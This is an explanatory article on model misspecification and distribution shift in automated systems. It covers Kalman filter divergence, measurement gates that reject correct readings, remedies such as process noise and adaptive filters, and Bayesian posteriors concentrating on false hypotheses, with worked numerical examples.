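# Model misspecification and overconfidence in automated decision systems under distribution shift

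## What it means for a system's model to be wrong

Many automated systems, including aircraft autopilots, hospital risk scores and software agents, act on an internal model, which is the set of assumptions, equations or learned parameters they use to predict what they should observe. The model may fail to match the world from the start, which statisticians call misspecification. Or the world may change later, so that new data come from a different process than the data used to build the model, which is called distribution shift. In either case, the system can keep acting on its predictions, with high stated confidence, after observations have contradicted them.

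Suppose the computer of a lander descending over the Moon estimates its altitude at 10,000 metres and its rate of descent at 50 metres per second (the numbers are illustrative). From these estimates and a stored map of the terrain, it predicts that the altimeter will read 9,950 metres one second later. The altimeter reads 9,962. The difference of 12 metres is the residual, the observation minus the prediction, which *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) writes as r = y − ŷ. In filtering, which merges predictions and measurements into a running estimate, the residual is called the innovation. The computer corrects its estimate by some part of the 12 metres and repeats the cycle. Many such systems also have a gate, which discards any measurement whose residual exceeds a set limit so that a single extreme reading cannot distort the estimate.

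A residual may mean only that a parameter needs adjusting, which more data can usually fix. Misspecification is a more serious fault because no setting of the parameters matches the process that produces the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines this formally. A model is a family of probability distributions p(·; θ), one for each value of the parameter θ. It is correctly specified if the data come from p(·; θ*) for some θ*, and misspecified if no such value exists.

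*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives a simple example of a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model of the machine is a straight line, y = βx. The true value of β, the rate of conversion when effort is close to zero, is 0.65. But the model leaves out friction, and the machine's real output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), a curve that falls further below the line y = 0.65x as effort grows. Changing β changes only the slope of the line, so no value of β makes the model match the curve.

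A model can be wrong without being overconfident. A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 95 in every 100 of its 95% intervals should contain the true value. It is overconfident when it states less uncertainty than its errors warrant, for example when only 60 of those 100 intervals contain the true value. A straight line with wide intervals could describe the machine with friction crudely and still be well calibrated. Calibration also depends on where the system is used. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* warns that a model well calibrated on the records of one Boston hospital can become severely miscalibrated at another site, where the patients, treatment protocols and documentation habits differ.

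### Uncertainty inside the model and error outside it

Designers often make a system report how unsure it is, and it is tempting to read that report as a measure of how wrong the system might be. Machine-learning researchers usually split the report in two. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as the scatter of an altimeter's readings. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. For a system that keeps many parameter settings in play, each with a weight, the standard calculation is:

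total variance = (average over settings of the predicted noise variance) + (variance over settings of the predicted mean)

The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic one. Both cover only settings that the model contains. If every setting errs in the same direction, their predictions agree, so the second term is small, and the sum has no separate term for the error they share.

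Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that for this reason such estimates are incomplete in principle. The estimates omit approximation error, which is the gap between the truth and the best setting available, and estimation bias, which is the systematic gap between that best setting and what training on limited data tends to produce. Some of the missing error is also wrongly counted as noise in the data. In one demonstration, they generated data from a curve that oscillates steeply on the left, with almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right, with much more noise. They then fitted a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained neural networks whose disagreement serves as the epistemic estimate. On the left, the networks failed to fit the curve, but the ensemble attributed the errors to noise and its epistemic estimate stayed low. Anyone reading the two estimates would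 have concluded that the data there were noisy and the model well informed, when the data had almost no noise and the model fitted them poorly.

This can happen even when the networks could represent the true curve, because training methods favour smooth solutions, so the problem is somewhat wider than strict misspecification. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting wind power, writes the missing part as a third term in the sum but says the term is hard to quantify in practice. It also notes that a misspecified model can give unreliable predictions without high stated uncertainty.

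### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift involves a change in the data, whereas in the machine example nothing changes over time and the model was wrong throughout. For a system that predicts an outcome y from an input x, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines distribution shift as a difference in the joint distribution of x and y between the training data and later data. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by which part of the joint distribution changed.

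In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast are different, but the correct label for a parked car is the same.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome still produces the same inputs as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the same symptoms become stronger evidence of the disease because more people have it. Suppose a cough appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. When 1% of the population is ill, a person with a cough has about a 7% chance of having the disease. When 20% are ill, the chance is 67%, but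 a diagnostic model built before the outbreak would still return 7%.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels. The same survey gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

These categories can overlap. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) loosely defines concept shift as any change in the relation of outcome to input. The pandemic example would also count as concept shift under this definition, because the probability of disease given a cough changed too. The categories differ in what stays fixed, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out which distributions change and which do not in each. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) finds that the usual measure of a changed relation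 is ill-defined where the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. The old data did not establish the relation there, so there is nothing to compare the new one with.

These kinds of shift tend to occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports drops in performance when models moved between institutions, and the sites differed greatly. At Duke University, 36 of the 78 test cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older.

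Covariate shift should be the mildest of the three if the model captured the true relation, since that relation still holds. O'Hagan computed the value β would approach with unlimited data from different ranges of effort: 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. The machine is the same in all three cases. A correct model would have one β for every range, but this model's best β depends on where the data lie, so a value learned in one range gives misleading predictions in another.

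### What a large residual can mean

Suppose the lander's altimeter reads 3 kilometres more than the computer predicted. This could be chance, since every sensor's readings scatter a little and occasionally a lot. The sensor could be faulty. Or the sensor could be right and the internal model wrong, perhaps because the stored map shows high ground where there is a crater. We can't tell from the residual alone which explanation is right. Jewson makes the same point about outliers, which analysts generally treat as a problem with the data but which could equally come from something missing in the model. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine thesis: a prediction always rests on several assumptions together, so we can't tell from a failed prediction alone which of them is false.

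Bayes' rule can be used to weigh the explanations. Each has a prior, its probability before the reading, and a likelihood, which measures how strongly it predicts that reading. Multiplying the two for each explanation and dividing by the total gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation after the reading. As an illustration, suppose ordinary scatter has a standard deviation of 20 metres. A residual of 3,000 metres is then 150 standard deviations out, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. A broken altimeter could return almost anything over a span of 10 kilometres, which gives a density of 0.0001 per metre. Errors in the terrain model spread over about half that span, which gives 0.0002 per metre.

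| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood (per metre) | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if a terrain-model error has prior 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.989 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Sensor fault | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 4.8% | practically 100% |
| Terrain-model error | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 95.2% | 0 |

The odds that the model is wrong are 20 to 1, the product of a factor of 10 from the priors and a factor of 2 from the likelihoods. Before the reading, an error in the map had a probability of one in a hundred, small enough that a designer might have left it out. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, warn against ignoring such small probabilities when deciding what to blame for a failed prediction.

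The last column shows the result of leaving out the possibility of a terrain-model error. With a prior of zero, that possibility stays at zero whatever the likelihood, so the system concludes with certainty from the same reading that the sensor is faulty. ispace (2023) describes a real lunar lander whose software made much the same judgement as it crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high.

Further evidence does not help such a system. If the lander had a second, independent altimeter that agreed with the first to within the ordinary scatter, the odds in favour of a map error in the original calculation would rise from 20 to 1 to more than two million to 1, because two broken instruments would hardly ever agree so closely. With the prior for a map error set to zero, the same calculation makes it nearly certain that both altimeters have failed. A prior of one in a million would have avoided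 this. The odds would have been 500 to 1 in favour of a sensor fault after the first reading, then about 280 to 1 in favour of a map error after the second. *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) recounts that the statistician Dennis Lindley named the warning against zero priors Cromwell's rule.

So a system with no hypothesis for its own error has to attribute any mismatch to the observation, however good the observation is. The design rarely states this zero probability as a number and usually just leaves out the option of a wrong model. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) describes a scheme for aircraft that compares measured airspeed and angle of attack with one-step-ahead predictions. If the residuals over a short window exceed a threshold, the rule declares the sensor faulty; otherwise it declares it fault-free. The threshold allows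 for chance, and the scheme estimates the wind, which removes one known source of model error, but the rule cannot report any other error in the model. This design is reasonable where sensors fail much more often than models do, but it is dangerous otherwise.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, caution that the obvious repair, adding a hypothesis for "none of the above", is no small technical fix. The map error in the table had a likelihood because it was roughly known how maps go wrong. Nobody can say how an unspecified error would distribute altimeter readings, and whatever likelihood the designer picks can move the posterior a great deal. Their broader point is that updating by Bayes' rule can never reach a hypothesis that wasn't included at the start: the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

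Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, holds that rejecting a theory only makes sense by comparison, when a rival gives the data a much higher probability. Gelman and Shalizi think that a model can be clearly failing before anyone has a replacement, and that comparing its predictions directly with the data can reveal this. Their view seems to describe human scientists better. But a machine that learns only by updating can reject a model only in favor of a rival, so if its designers supplied none, something outside the updating has to check the model.

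### Why more data do not cure misspecification

It would be natural to expect a long enough run of observations to correct a wrong model. O'Hagan's machine shows why it does not. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, he fitted the straight line to samples of different sizes:

| Observations | Estimate of β (true value 0.65) | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
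| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

With 11 observations, the true value lies about 3 standard deviations from the estimate, and with 91, it lies between 6 and 7 standard deviations away. The estimate hardly changes, but the stated uncertainty shrinks, approaching zero around a wrong value as observations accumulate. This happens because the standard deviation measures only the contribution of noise, which more observations average out. The error caused by friction remains the same regardless of sample size. The model includes only straight lines, so more data can help identify the closest line but can't make the model fit a curve.

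A wrong model can distort predictions as well as parameter estimates. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools, and the model has the wrong formula for the cooling. Fitted to 91 observations of the early warming alone, the model predicted a peak temperature of 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the real peak was 12.17.

Admitting that the model is imperfect only partly helps. O'Hagan added to the straight line an unknown correction that could vary with effort. The stated uncertainty became much wider and no longer shrank misleadingly, but the estimate still missed the true value. Any β can reproduce the observations perfectly when combined with a suitable correction, so the observations alone cannot separate β from the correction. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who published the full study of the machine, recovered the true value only after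 they supplied realistic prior knowledge about the correction. They knew from thinking about the machine, not from a larger sample, that with friction the shortfall is zero at zero effort and grows from there.

More data make a wrong model easier to detect, if someone checks the fit. Gelman and Shalizi write that in social science, their own field, an analyst with enough data, often only a moderate amount, could reject any model now in use. The 91 observations that make the estimate of β look more certain also begin to show the bend in the curve, but the fitting procedure outputs only the estimate, so someone has to plot the residuals to see it.

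## Filters that stop responding to their measurements, 1960 to 1980

Engineers ran into confident but wrong models as early as the 1960s, in navigation computers. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. AGARD's *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering* (1970), a textbook from NATO's aerospace research group, explains that Kalman's equations could run step by step on a digital computer, whereas Norbert Wiener's older method required solving an integral equation. McGee and Schmidt's *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* (1985) recounts the first publicly known application, which came soon afterwards at NASA's Ames Research Center, in studies of how to navigate the Apollo capsule around the Moon. Within a few years engineers were finding filters whose calculated uncertainty kept shrinking while their errors grew,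 a problem they called divergence.

### One step of the filter

A Kalman filter keeps two numbers for each quantity it tracks. One is the estimate, and the other is P, the variance of the estimate's error, whose square root is the reported standard deviation. Take the lander again, with a predicted altitude whose variance P is 100 (a standard deviation of 10 metres) and an altimeter whose noise has a variance R of 400 (20 metres). For each measurement, the filter goes through four steps:

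1. Predict. The model carries the estimate forward to the time of the next measurement and adds to P an amount Q, called process noise, which is the designer's allowance for whatever the model leaves out. The figure of 100 already includes it.
2. Form the residual, which is the same 12 metres as before.
3. Compute the gain, K = P/(P + R). Here K = 100/500 = 0.2.
4. Update. The estimate moves by K times the residual, which is 2.4 metres, and P shrinks to (1 − K)P, which is 80.

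After an update with gain K, the expected squared error is (1 − K)²P + K²R, where P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is what remains of the prediction error, and the second is the noise that the measurement adds. The sum is smallest at K = P/(P + R), where it equals (1 − K)P. *A Guided Tour of Kalman Filtering* (Hampton, 1975) derives the same result for multiple quantities at once, such as position and velocity, with P as a matrix. The gain is small when P is small relative to R, so a filter that reports a precise estimate responds weakly to new measurements.

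### Certain and wrong

P depends on its own previous value, on Q and on R. The residual appears nowhere in its calculation. In the basic linear filter, an engineer could therefore compute every future value of P and K before the first measurement arrives. (In the extended Kalman filter, which handles curved equations by approximating them with straight lines near the current estimate, P also depends on where the estimate is, but still not on how well the predictions are doing.)

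The simplest case is a filter built to estimate a constant, with R = 1 and no process noise. After one measurement, P is 1. At the second, K = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and P falls to 1/2. At the third, both are 1/3. After n measurements both equal 1/n, and the estimate is the average of all the readings, as Hampton shows for a constant voltage. P depends only on the number of readings, so it is 1/3 after 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 and also after 1, 50 and 2,000.

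Now suppose the true value rises by 0.1 at every step instead of staying constant. The estimate is the average of all the true values so far, so it falls further behind at each step. The table leaves out measurement noise, which adds a random error about as large as the reported standard deviation. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Step | True value | Estimate | Error | Reported standard deviation |
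|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 10.05 | 9.95 | 0.07 |

By step 100 the error is almost 50 times the reported standard deviation. As with O'Hagan's straight line, the reported standard deviation accounts only for noise, but here the true value is also moving away from the estimate.

The filter's arithmetic works when its assumptions hold. *Kalman Filtering Based Flight Management System Modeling for AAM Aircraft* (2026) describes a test with 500 simulated runs at each of five noise levels, in which the true noise was exactly what the filter assumed. The reported uncertainty matched the actual errors at every level. A designer can use such a test to find mistakes in the code, but not to check whether the assumed noise is right for a real aircraft.

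### Gates and the readings they shut out

An average gives some weight to every reading, including one from a broken sensor. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a report for US Navy safety engineers, describes a filter given ten noisy readings of a vehicle standing at 1 foot, then an eleventh of 10 feet from a failed sensor. A plain average would have jumped from 0.85 to 1.68 feet. The filter's gate, set at three standard deviations, discarded the last reading and left the estimate unchanged. Failed instruments and noise spikes usually produce very large residuals like this one, so a gate at five standard deviations or more can reject those readings and still admit ones that are merely unlikely.

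NASA's handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) gives a different reason for gates. The straight-line approximations in an extended Kalman filter hold only near the current estimate, so a very large correction can make them badly wrong. The handbook therefore calls gates essential for these filters even if every sensor works perfectly, and unnecessary for purely linear ones. The advice about linear filters seems to assume working sensors, since the Navy's failed sensor would have disturbed a linear filter too.

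The usual gate computes r²/(P + R), the squared residual divided by the variance the filter predicts for it, and discards the reading if the result is too large. With one measurement at a time, a limit of four standard deviations corresponds to a value of 16. The test therefore depends on the filter's own P, whether or not P is right.

If the true value in the drifting example were constant, this gate would discard about one good reading in 16,000. With the drift, the average residual at step n is 0.05n, while the limit stays just above 4. The gate discards roughly 2% of correct readings at step 40 and 15% at step 60. At step 81 the average residual, 4.05, passes the limit of 4.02, and from then on the gate discards most correct readings.

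The exclusion then sustains itself, because a discarded reading changes neither the estimate nor P. The estimate stays at about 4.05 and the limit at about 4.02 while the true value keeps rising. The error is 5.95 by step 100, one unit larger than without the gate, and 15.95 by step 200. The reported standard deviation is 0.11 throughout. Noise occasionally brings a reading back inside the gate, but the estimate still can't catch up. No accepted residual can exceed about 4, and the gain is about 1/81, so the largest possible correction is 0.05, half of the true value's increase in one step. By step 120, only about one reading in 20,000 is accepted.

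The sensor in this example never fails, but anyone reading the log would see a long run of discarded readings and might well suspect it. The ispace lander and Japan's Hitomi satellite, which was lost in 2016, also discarded correct readings. Cantone and Chirkis describe the general pattern, in which a force missing from the model drives the real motion away from the predicted motion until the filter rejects every measurement. Their example is a satellite whose model leaves out the extra drag that occurs when uneven heating makes the atmosphere swell.

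A gate can also reject good readings when the model of the motion is correct. In another of the Navy experiments, the vehicle really was stationary and the noise was ordinary, but the gate was set at one standard deviation and accepted only four of ten correct readings. Timing errors can have the same effect. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that a camera-based sensor may deliver its result late because the image takes time to process. If the vehicle is moving fast and the filter ignores the delay, the gate may discard an accurate measurement because the filter compared it with a prediction for the wrong moment.

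### How engineers found and analysed divergence

Orbit determination was a likely place for divergence. The equations of orbital motion are very accurate, which made it tempting to leave out process noise, and tracking went on long enough for the filter's error covariance, P, to become tiny. In April 1964, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center began funding a year of work on the filter's stability in orbit determination. *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination* (Sherman, 1965) reported that work. Schlee, Standish and Toda published *Divergence in the Kalman Filter* in 1967.

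Analysts needed to know how far the actual error could depart from the reported one, so they calculated both. For the drifting example, the two calculations are:

reported variance: new P = (1 − K)(P + Q)

actual error: new e = (1 − K)(e + 0.1) − K × (measurement noise)

The drift of 0.1 enters only the second line. *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) derived a general form of this comparison for systems with errors in both the equations of motion and the noise variances, and gave conditions that guarantee the actual error stays bounded. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared actual and computed variances as the assumed noise changed.

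This method is still in use. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) notes that under a wrong model the reported variances "no longer represent the actual estimation errors", and gives exact formulas for the actual errors along a chosen trajectory, using computation that grows linearly with the trajectory's length. But the second line requires the true drift, which a designer can choose in a simulation but a filter in flight doesn't have. The comparison therefore shows how badly a design would cope only with errors that someone has thought to test.

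Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, distinguished true divergence, in which the actual error grows without limit, from apparent divergence, in which the error stays bounded but is much larger than the filter's own estimate of it. The filter in the table shows true divergence. Fitzgerald also showed that assuming more process noise may or may not fix the problem.

Some divergence had a numerical cause. *Decoupled Kalman Filters for Phased Array Radar Tracking* (Daum and Fitzgerald, 1983), which draws on work with large radars that tracked satellites and missiles, considers a filter that estimates position and velocity with no process noise. The filter's uncertainties all shrink towards zero, but at different rates, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest grows without limit. In those radars, it could easily reach ten million. The larger the ratio, the more the calculation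 can magnify small errors such as rounding, so the numerical danger grows as the reported accuracy improves. McGee and Schmidt describe a "square-root" form of the equations, first flight-tested in 1972, that reduced the problem on small onboard computers. It protects against rounding errors but doesn't correct for a force missing from the filter's model.

### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to set Q above zero. P then stops shrinking, the gain settles at a fixed value, and the estimate lags the true value by a constant amount. With Q = 0.01, the gain settles at 0.095. Each step adds 0.1 to the error and each update removes 9.5% of it, so the error after an update levels off at about 0.95. The error is therefore bounded, but it is still about three times the reported standard deviation of 0.31. The table gives the results for other values of Q after the filter has settled.

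| Q | Gain K | Average lag | Random error | Total typical error | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (at step 100) | 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

A larger Q reduces the lag but lets in more noise. For this drift, Q = 0.1 is about the best choice, and the reported uncertainty then roughly matches the actual error. But if the true value had been constant, the filter's random error would have stayed at 0.40 with this Q, while averaging 100 readings could have reduced it to 0.10. Cantone and Chirkis found the same trade-off with a vehicle that moved at about 0.1 feet per second while their filter's model assumed it was stationary. With Q at 0.001, the estimate was smooth but drifted away from the truth. With Q at 1, it followed the measurements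 almost exactly, so they questioned whether the filter was of any use.

Process noise also widens the gate during a run of discarded readings, because it makes P grow. If the true value jumps by 10 and stays there, the four-deviation gate would discard about 515 readings before it widened enough to admit the new value with Q = 0.01, and about 50 with Q = 0.1. With Q = 0 it would never widen.

The drifting example also suggests how extra process noise can fail. The lag is proportional to the drift per step, so if that drift keeps increasing, the lag grows without limit for any fixed Q. Adding the missing quantity to the model works better. A filter that estimates the rate of drift as well as the value follows a steady drift with no average lag, although it needs more data and will fall behind an accelerating drift. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends estimating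 sensor biases in this way and accounting for accelerations that the model leaves out. It prefers bias models in which the value wanders but tends to return to zero, because a bias modelled as constant can become stale, and one modelled as wandering freely can overflow the computer's number range during a long gap in measurements.

A simpler approach, fading memory, multiplies P by a factor slightly above 1 at every step, which gives old readings less and less weight. With a factor of 1.1 in the example, the gain settles at 0.091 and the average lag at 1.0. But the filter discounts good information at the same rate as bad, and during a gap in measurements P grows exponentially, by a factor of about 117 over 50 steps. Some designers instead set a floor for P. By 1983 adding process noise or setting a floor was standard practice, but Daum and Fitzgerald warned that the numerical trouble could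 become severe before either took effect.

Unlike these remedies, adaptive filters let the residuals influence P. Raman Mehra showed in 1970 how to estimate Q and R from the residuals as they arrive. If the residuals are larger than P + R predicts, one of the variances is too small, but the size of the residuals alone doesn't identify which. Raising R makes the filter respond less to its measurements, when a drifting value requires it to respond more. Mehra's method separates the two cases using the correlation between successive residuals, because sensor noise is usually unrelated from one reading to the next, while an error in the model tends to persist. Estimating correlations takes many readings, so the method is slow to adjust after a sudden change, and a persistent sensor fault can be mistaken for an error in the model.

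A bank of models runs several filters side by side and uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well each predicts the measurements. Suppose a second filter in the example allows for the drift of 0.1, and the two start with equal weight. The odds in its favour would typically be about 28 to 1 by step 20 and 76,000 to 1 by step 30, long before the gate starts to discard most readings. Each added model requires more computation, and the method depends on the bank including a good model. If all the models are wrong, the weight usually gathers on the least bad one, a result Robert Berk stated in general form in 1966.

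### Testing the residuals

The residuals show evidence of a model error well before the gate cuts off the measurements. AGARD's textbook proves that the residuals of a correct filter are white noise, meaning each is uncorrelated with all the others. If the last few residuals helped to predict the next one, they would contain information that the filter had not used. In the drifting example, the residuals soon become nearly all positive, which is very unlikely under a correct model.

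A gate tests one residual at a time and misses this. Averaging the last ten residuals reduces their noise by a factor of about three, and the average passes four standard deviations at about step 31, fifty steps before a typical single residual does. A chi-square test sums r²/(P + R) over the same ten residuals and compares the total with the value expected from a correct filter, which is about ten. It reaches the same level of significance at about step 38, later than the average, because squaring discards the residuals' shared sign. However, it can detect scatter that is too large in both directions, which an average would miss.

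These tests can also expose a faulty filter when its gate discards few readings. With Q = 0.01, the average residual is about one expected standard deviation, so the gate discards roughly one correct reading in 700. The average of twenty such residuals, however, is about 4.5 of its own expected standard deviations from zero. The tests have to include the residuals of discarded readings, or the gate will remove evidence of the error. Longer windows detect smaller errors but take longer to do so. A sensor with a slowly growing bias would fail the tests in much the same way as a drifting value.

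### Present guidance and recent research

Cantone and Chirkis give safety engineers a list of symptoms and their likely causes. If a filter rejects all its measurements, the gate is probably too tight or Q too small. If it runs smoothly but departs from the truth, a likely cause is something missing from the model. If it goes wrong mainly during hard manoeuvres, the gate is probably discarding valid readings. They distinguish these faults from a poor starting value of P, which a few measurements normally correct. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (2026) supports that distinction mathematically by showing that, under certain conditions, the effect of a wrong starting estimate fades when the rest of the model is right.

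NASA's guidance includes ways for people to overrule the filter when necessary. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a three-way setting for each type of measurement: apply the gate as usual, reject all measurements, or accept all measurements. NASA's 2020 list adds a command to reset P without changing the estimate, and a backup trajectory, unaltered by measurements, from which the filter can restart.

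In the drifting example, forcing measurements through the gate would not be enough. At step 200 the error is 15.95, but P is still 1/80, so a forced reading would move the estimate by only 0.2. Resetting P to 100 would raise the gain to 0.99 and widen the gate to about 40, so the next reading would pass unforced and remove nearly all of the error. But the filter would follow a broken sensor just as readily, so the operator needs an independent reason to believe the measurement before resetting P.

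NASA says that no failure in over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and many others was attributed to an extended Kalman filter. Those missions had people on the ground, and often on board, who could intervene, so the record is weaker evidence about filters that operate alone. In a foreword to Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook, Robert Bishop of Texas A&M warns that engineers sometimes skip the simulations that would test whether P is realistic, and then become overconfident in the estimates during a mission. He adds that many of the methods Apollo and Shuttle navigators used to check their filters seem to have been lost.

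Some recent designs include uncertainty about the noise model in P. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (Low, Bell and D'Amico, 2025) presents software for satellites flying in formation. The software uses a "consider" filter, which counts the uncertainty of certain doubtful quantities in P without trying to estimate them. The reported uncertainty therefore better reflects the doubts that the designers listed, but it still omits any they didn't think of.

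Other methods gradually reduce a measurement's weight, where a gate would either accept or discard it. *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (2026) applies this to ensemble filters, which represent uncertainty by a set of simulated states, and proves that a single bad measurement has only a limited effect on an update. It also warns that discarding information can be harmful when the measurements are barely sufficient to control the prediction errors. A filter with a drifting model is in this situation, where using its large residuals matters most.

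Researchers are also training neural networks to do part of the filter's work. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) describes a test of one such design on simulated motion, with a true process-noise variance ten times the value given to the filters and occasional outliers in the measurements. The network was trained on 2,400 simulated trajectories, and its final test used 300 others. A network trained this way can learn to correct for errors present in its training data, including a process-noise variance set ten times too low. A test on the same kind of simulated motion can't show whether the network would also correct for a force absent from the training trajectories.

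## Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false, 1966 to 2026

Bayesian updating, like the weighting of a bank of Kalman filters, favours the least bad hypothesis. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis, or set of hypotheses, closest to the true process, however far away that is. The probability assigned to the closest hypothesis can therefore approach 100% even when every hypothesis is false.

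### How a false hypothesis wins

"Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true process g and a hypothesis p, it is the average, over data y from the true process, of a logarithm:

KL(g, p) = average of log[g(y)/p(y)]

Suppose a coin is fair and the hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6. (All the coin figures in this section are illustrative.) Half the tosses are heads, each contributing log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and half are tails, each contributing log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The divergence is the average of these contributions, 0.020. It is zero only when the hypothesis matches the true process exactly.

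This distance decides the outcome because of how the odds between two hypotheses change. Each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave it, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. On average, the addition equals the difference between the two divergences. After n observations,

log odds of A over B ≈ n × [KL(truth, B) − KL(truth, A)]

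As data accumulate, the odds in favour of the hypothesis closer to the truth grow exponentially, even if both hypotheses are poor. For example, if a fair coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses, the odds are about 75 trillion to 1 in favour of a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.9 over one that gives it 0.95, even though about 90 heads would be expected under the first. The posterior probabilities of the listed hypotheses have to sum to 1, so a failure they all share cancels out and doesn't lower any of them.

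A more flexible model doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. If the prior excludes the true process, then under certain conditions the posterior still concentrates near the points closest to it that the prior allows.

Bayesian updating can strongly favour one of two equally wrong hypotheses. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, and both start with equal probability. Of 1,000 tosses, 520 are heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. There are 40 more heads than tails, so the final odds are 1.5 to the power 40, or about 11 million to 1 for 0.6. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven in about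 22% of 1,000-toss runs. With 480 heads, the odds would have been about 11 million to 1 for 0.4.

Both hypotheses are the same distance from the truth, 0.020, so the log odds wander with no tendency to move towards either one. Their typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The chance that the posterior gives more than 99% to one hypothesis is 27% after 100 tosses, 73% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. More data therefore make the system more certain, but which hypothesis it favours depends on chance.

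Berk's theorem allows for this case. The set of closest hypotheses may contain more than one point, and the posterior need not settle within that set. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single point, again without assuming the model is true.

Biologists found the same behaviour in phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where Bayesian programs had long assigned implausibly high probabilities to particular trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, offered an explanation that matches the coin example. When the models being compared are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian selection tends to support one with high confidence and reject the others. Each hypothesis here combines a tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches, so an error in the DNA model can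 make every hypothesis false, including the one with the correct tree.

*Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (2008) noted that confidence seemed to grow faster than accuracy as data increased, and reported better results with new priors on branch lengths. But when *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data* (2025) compared five methods on simulated data, for which the correct tree is known, all five overestimated the support for groups of related species or samples. The Bayesian program MrBayes was the second most overconfident.

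### Credible intervals of the wrong width

A system that estimates a continuous quantity usually reports a credible interval, a range that contains the quantity with a stated posterior probability. If the model is correct and there are enough data, these intervals are well calibrated. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution, but generally with the wrong width, so the intervals may be poorly calibrated.

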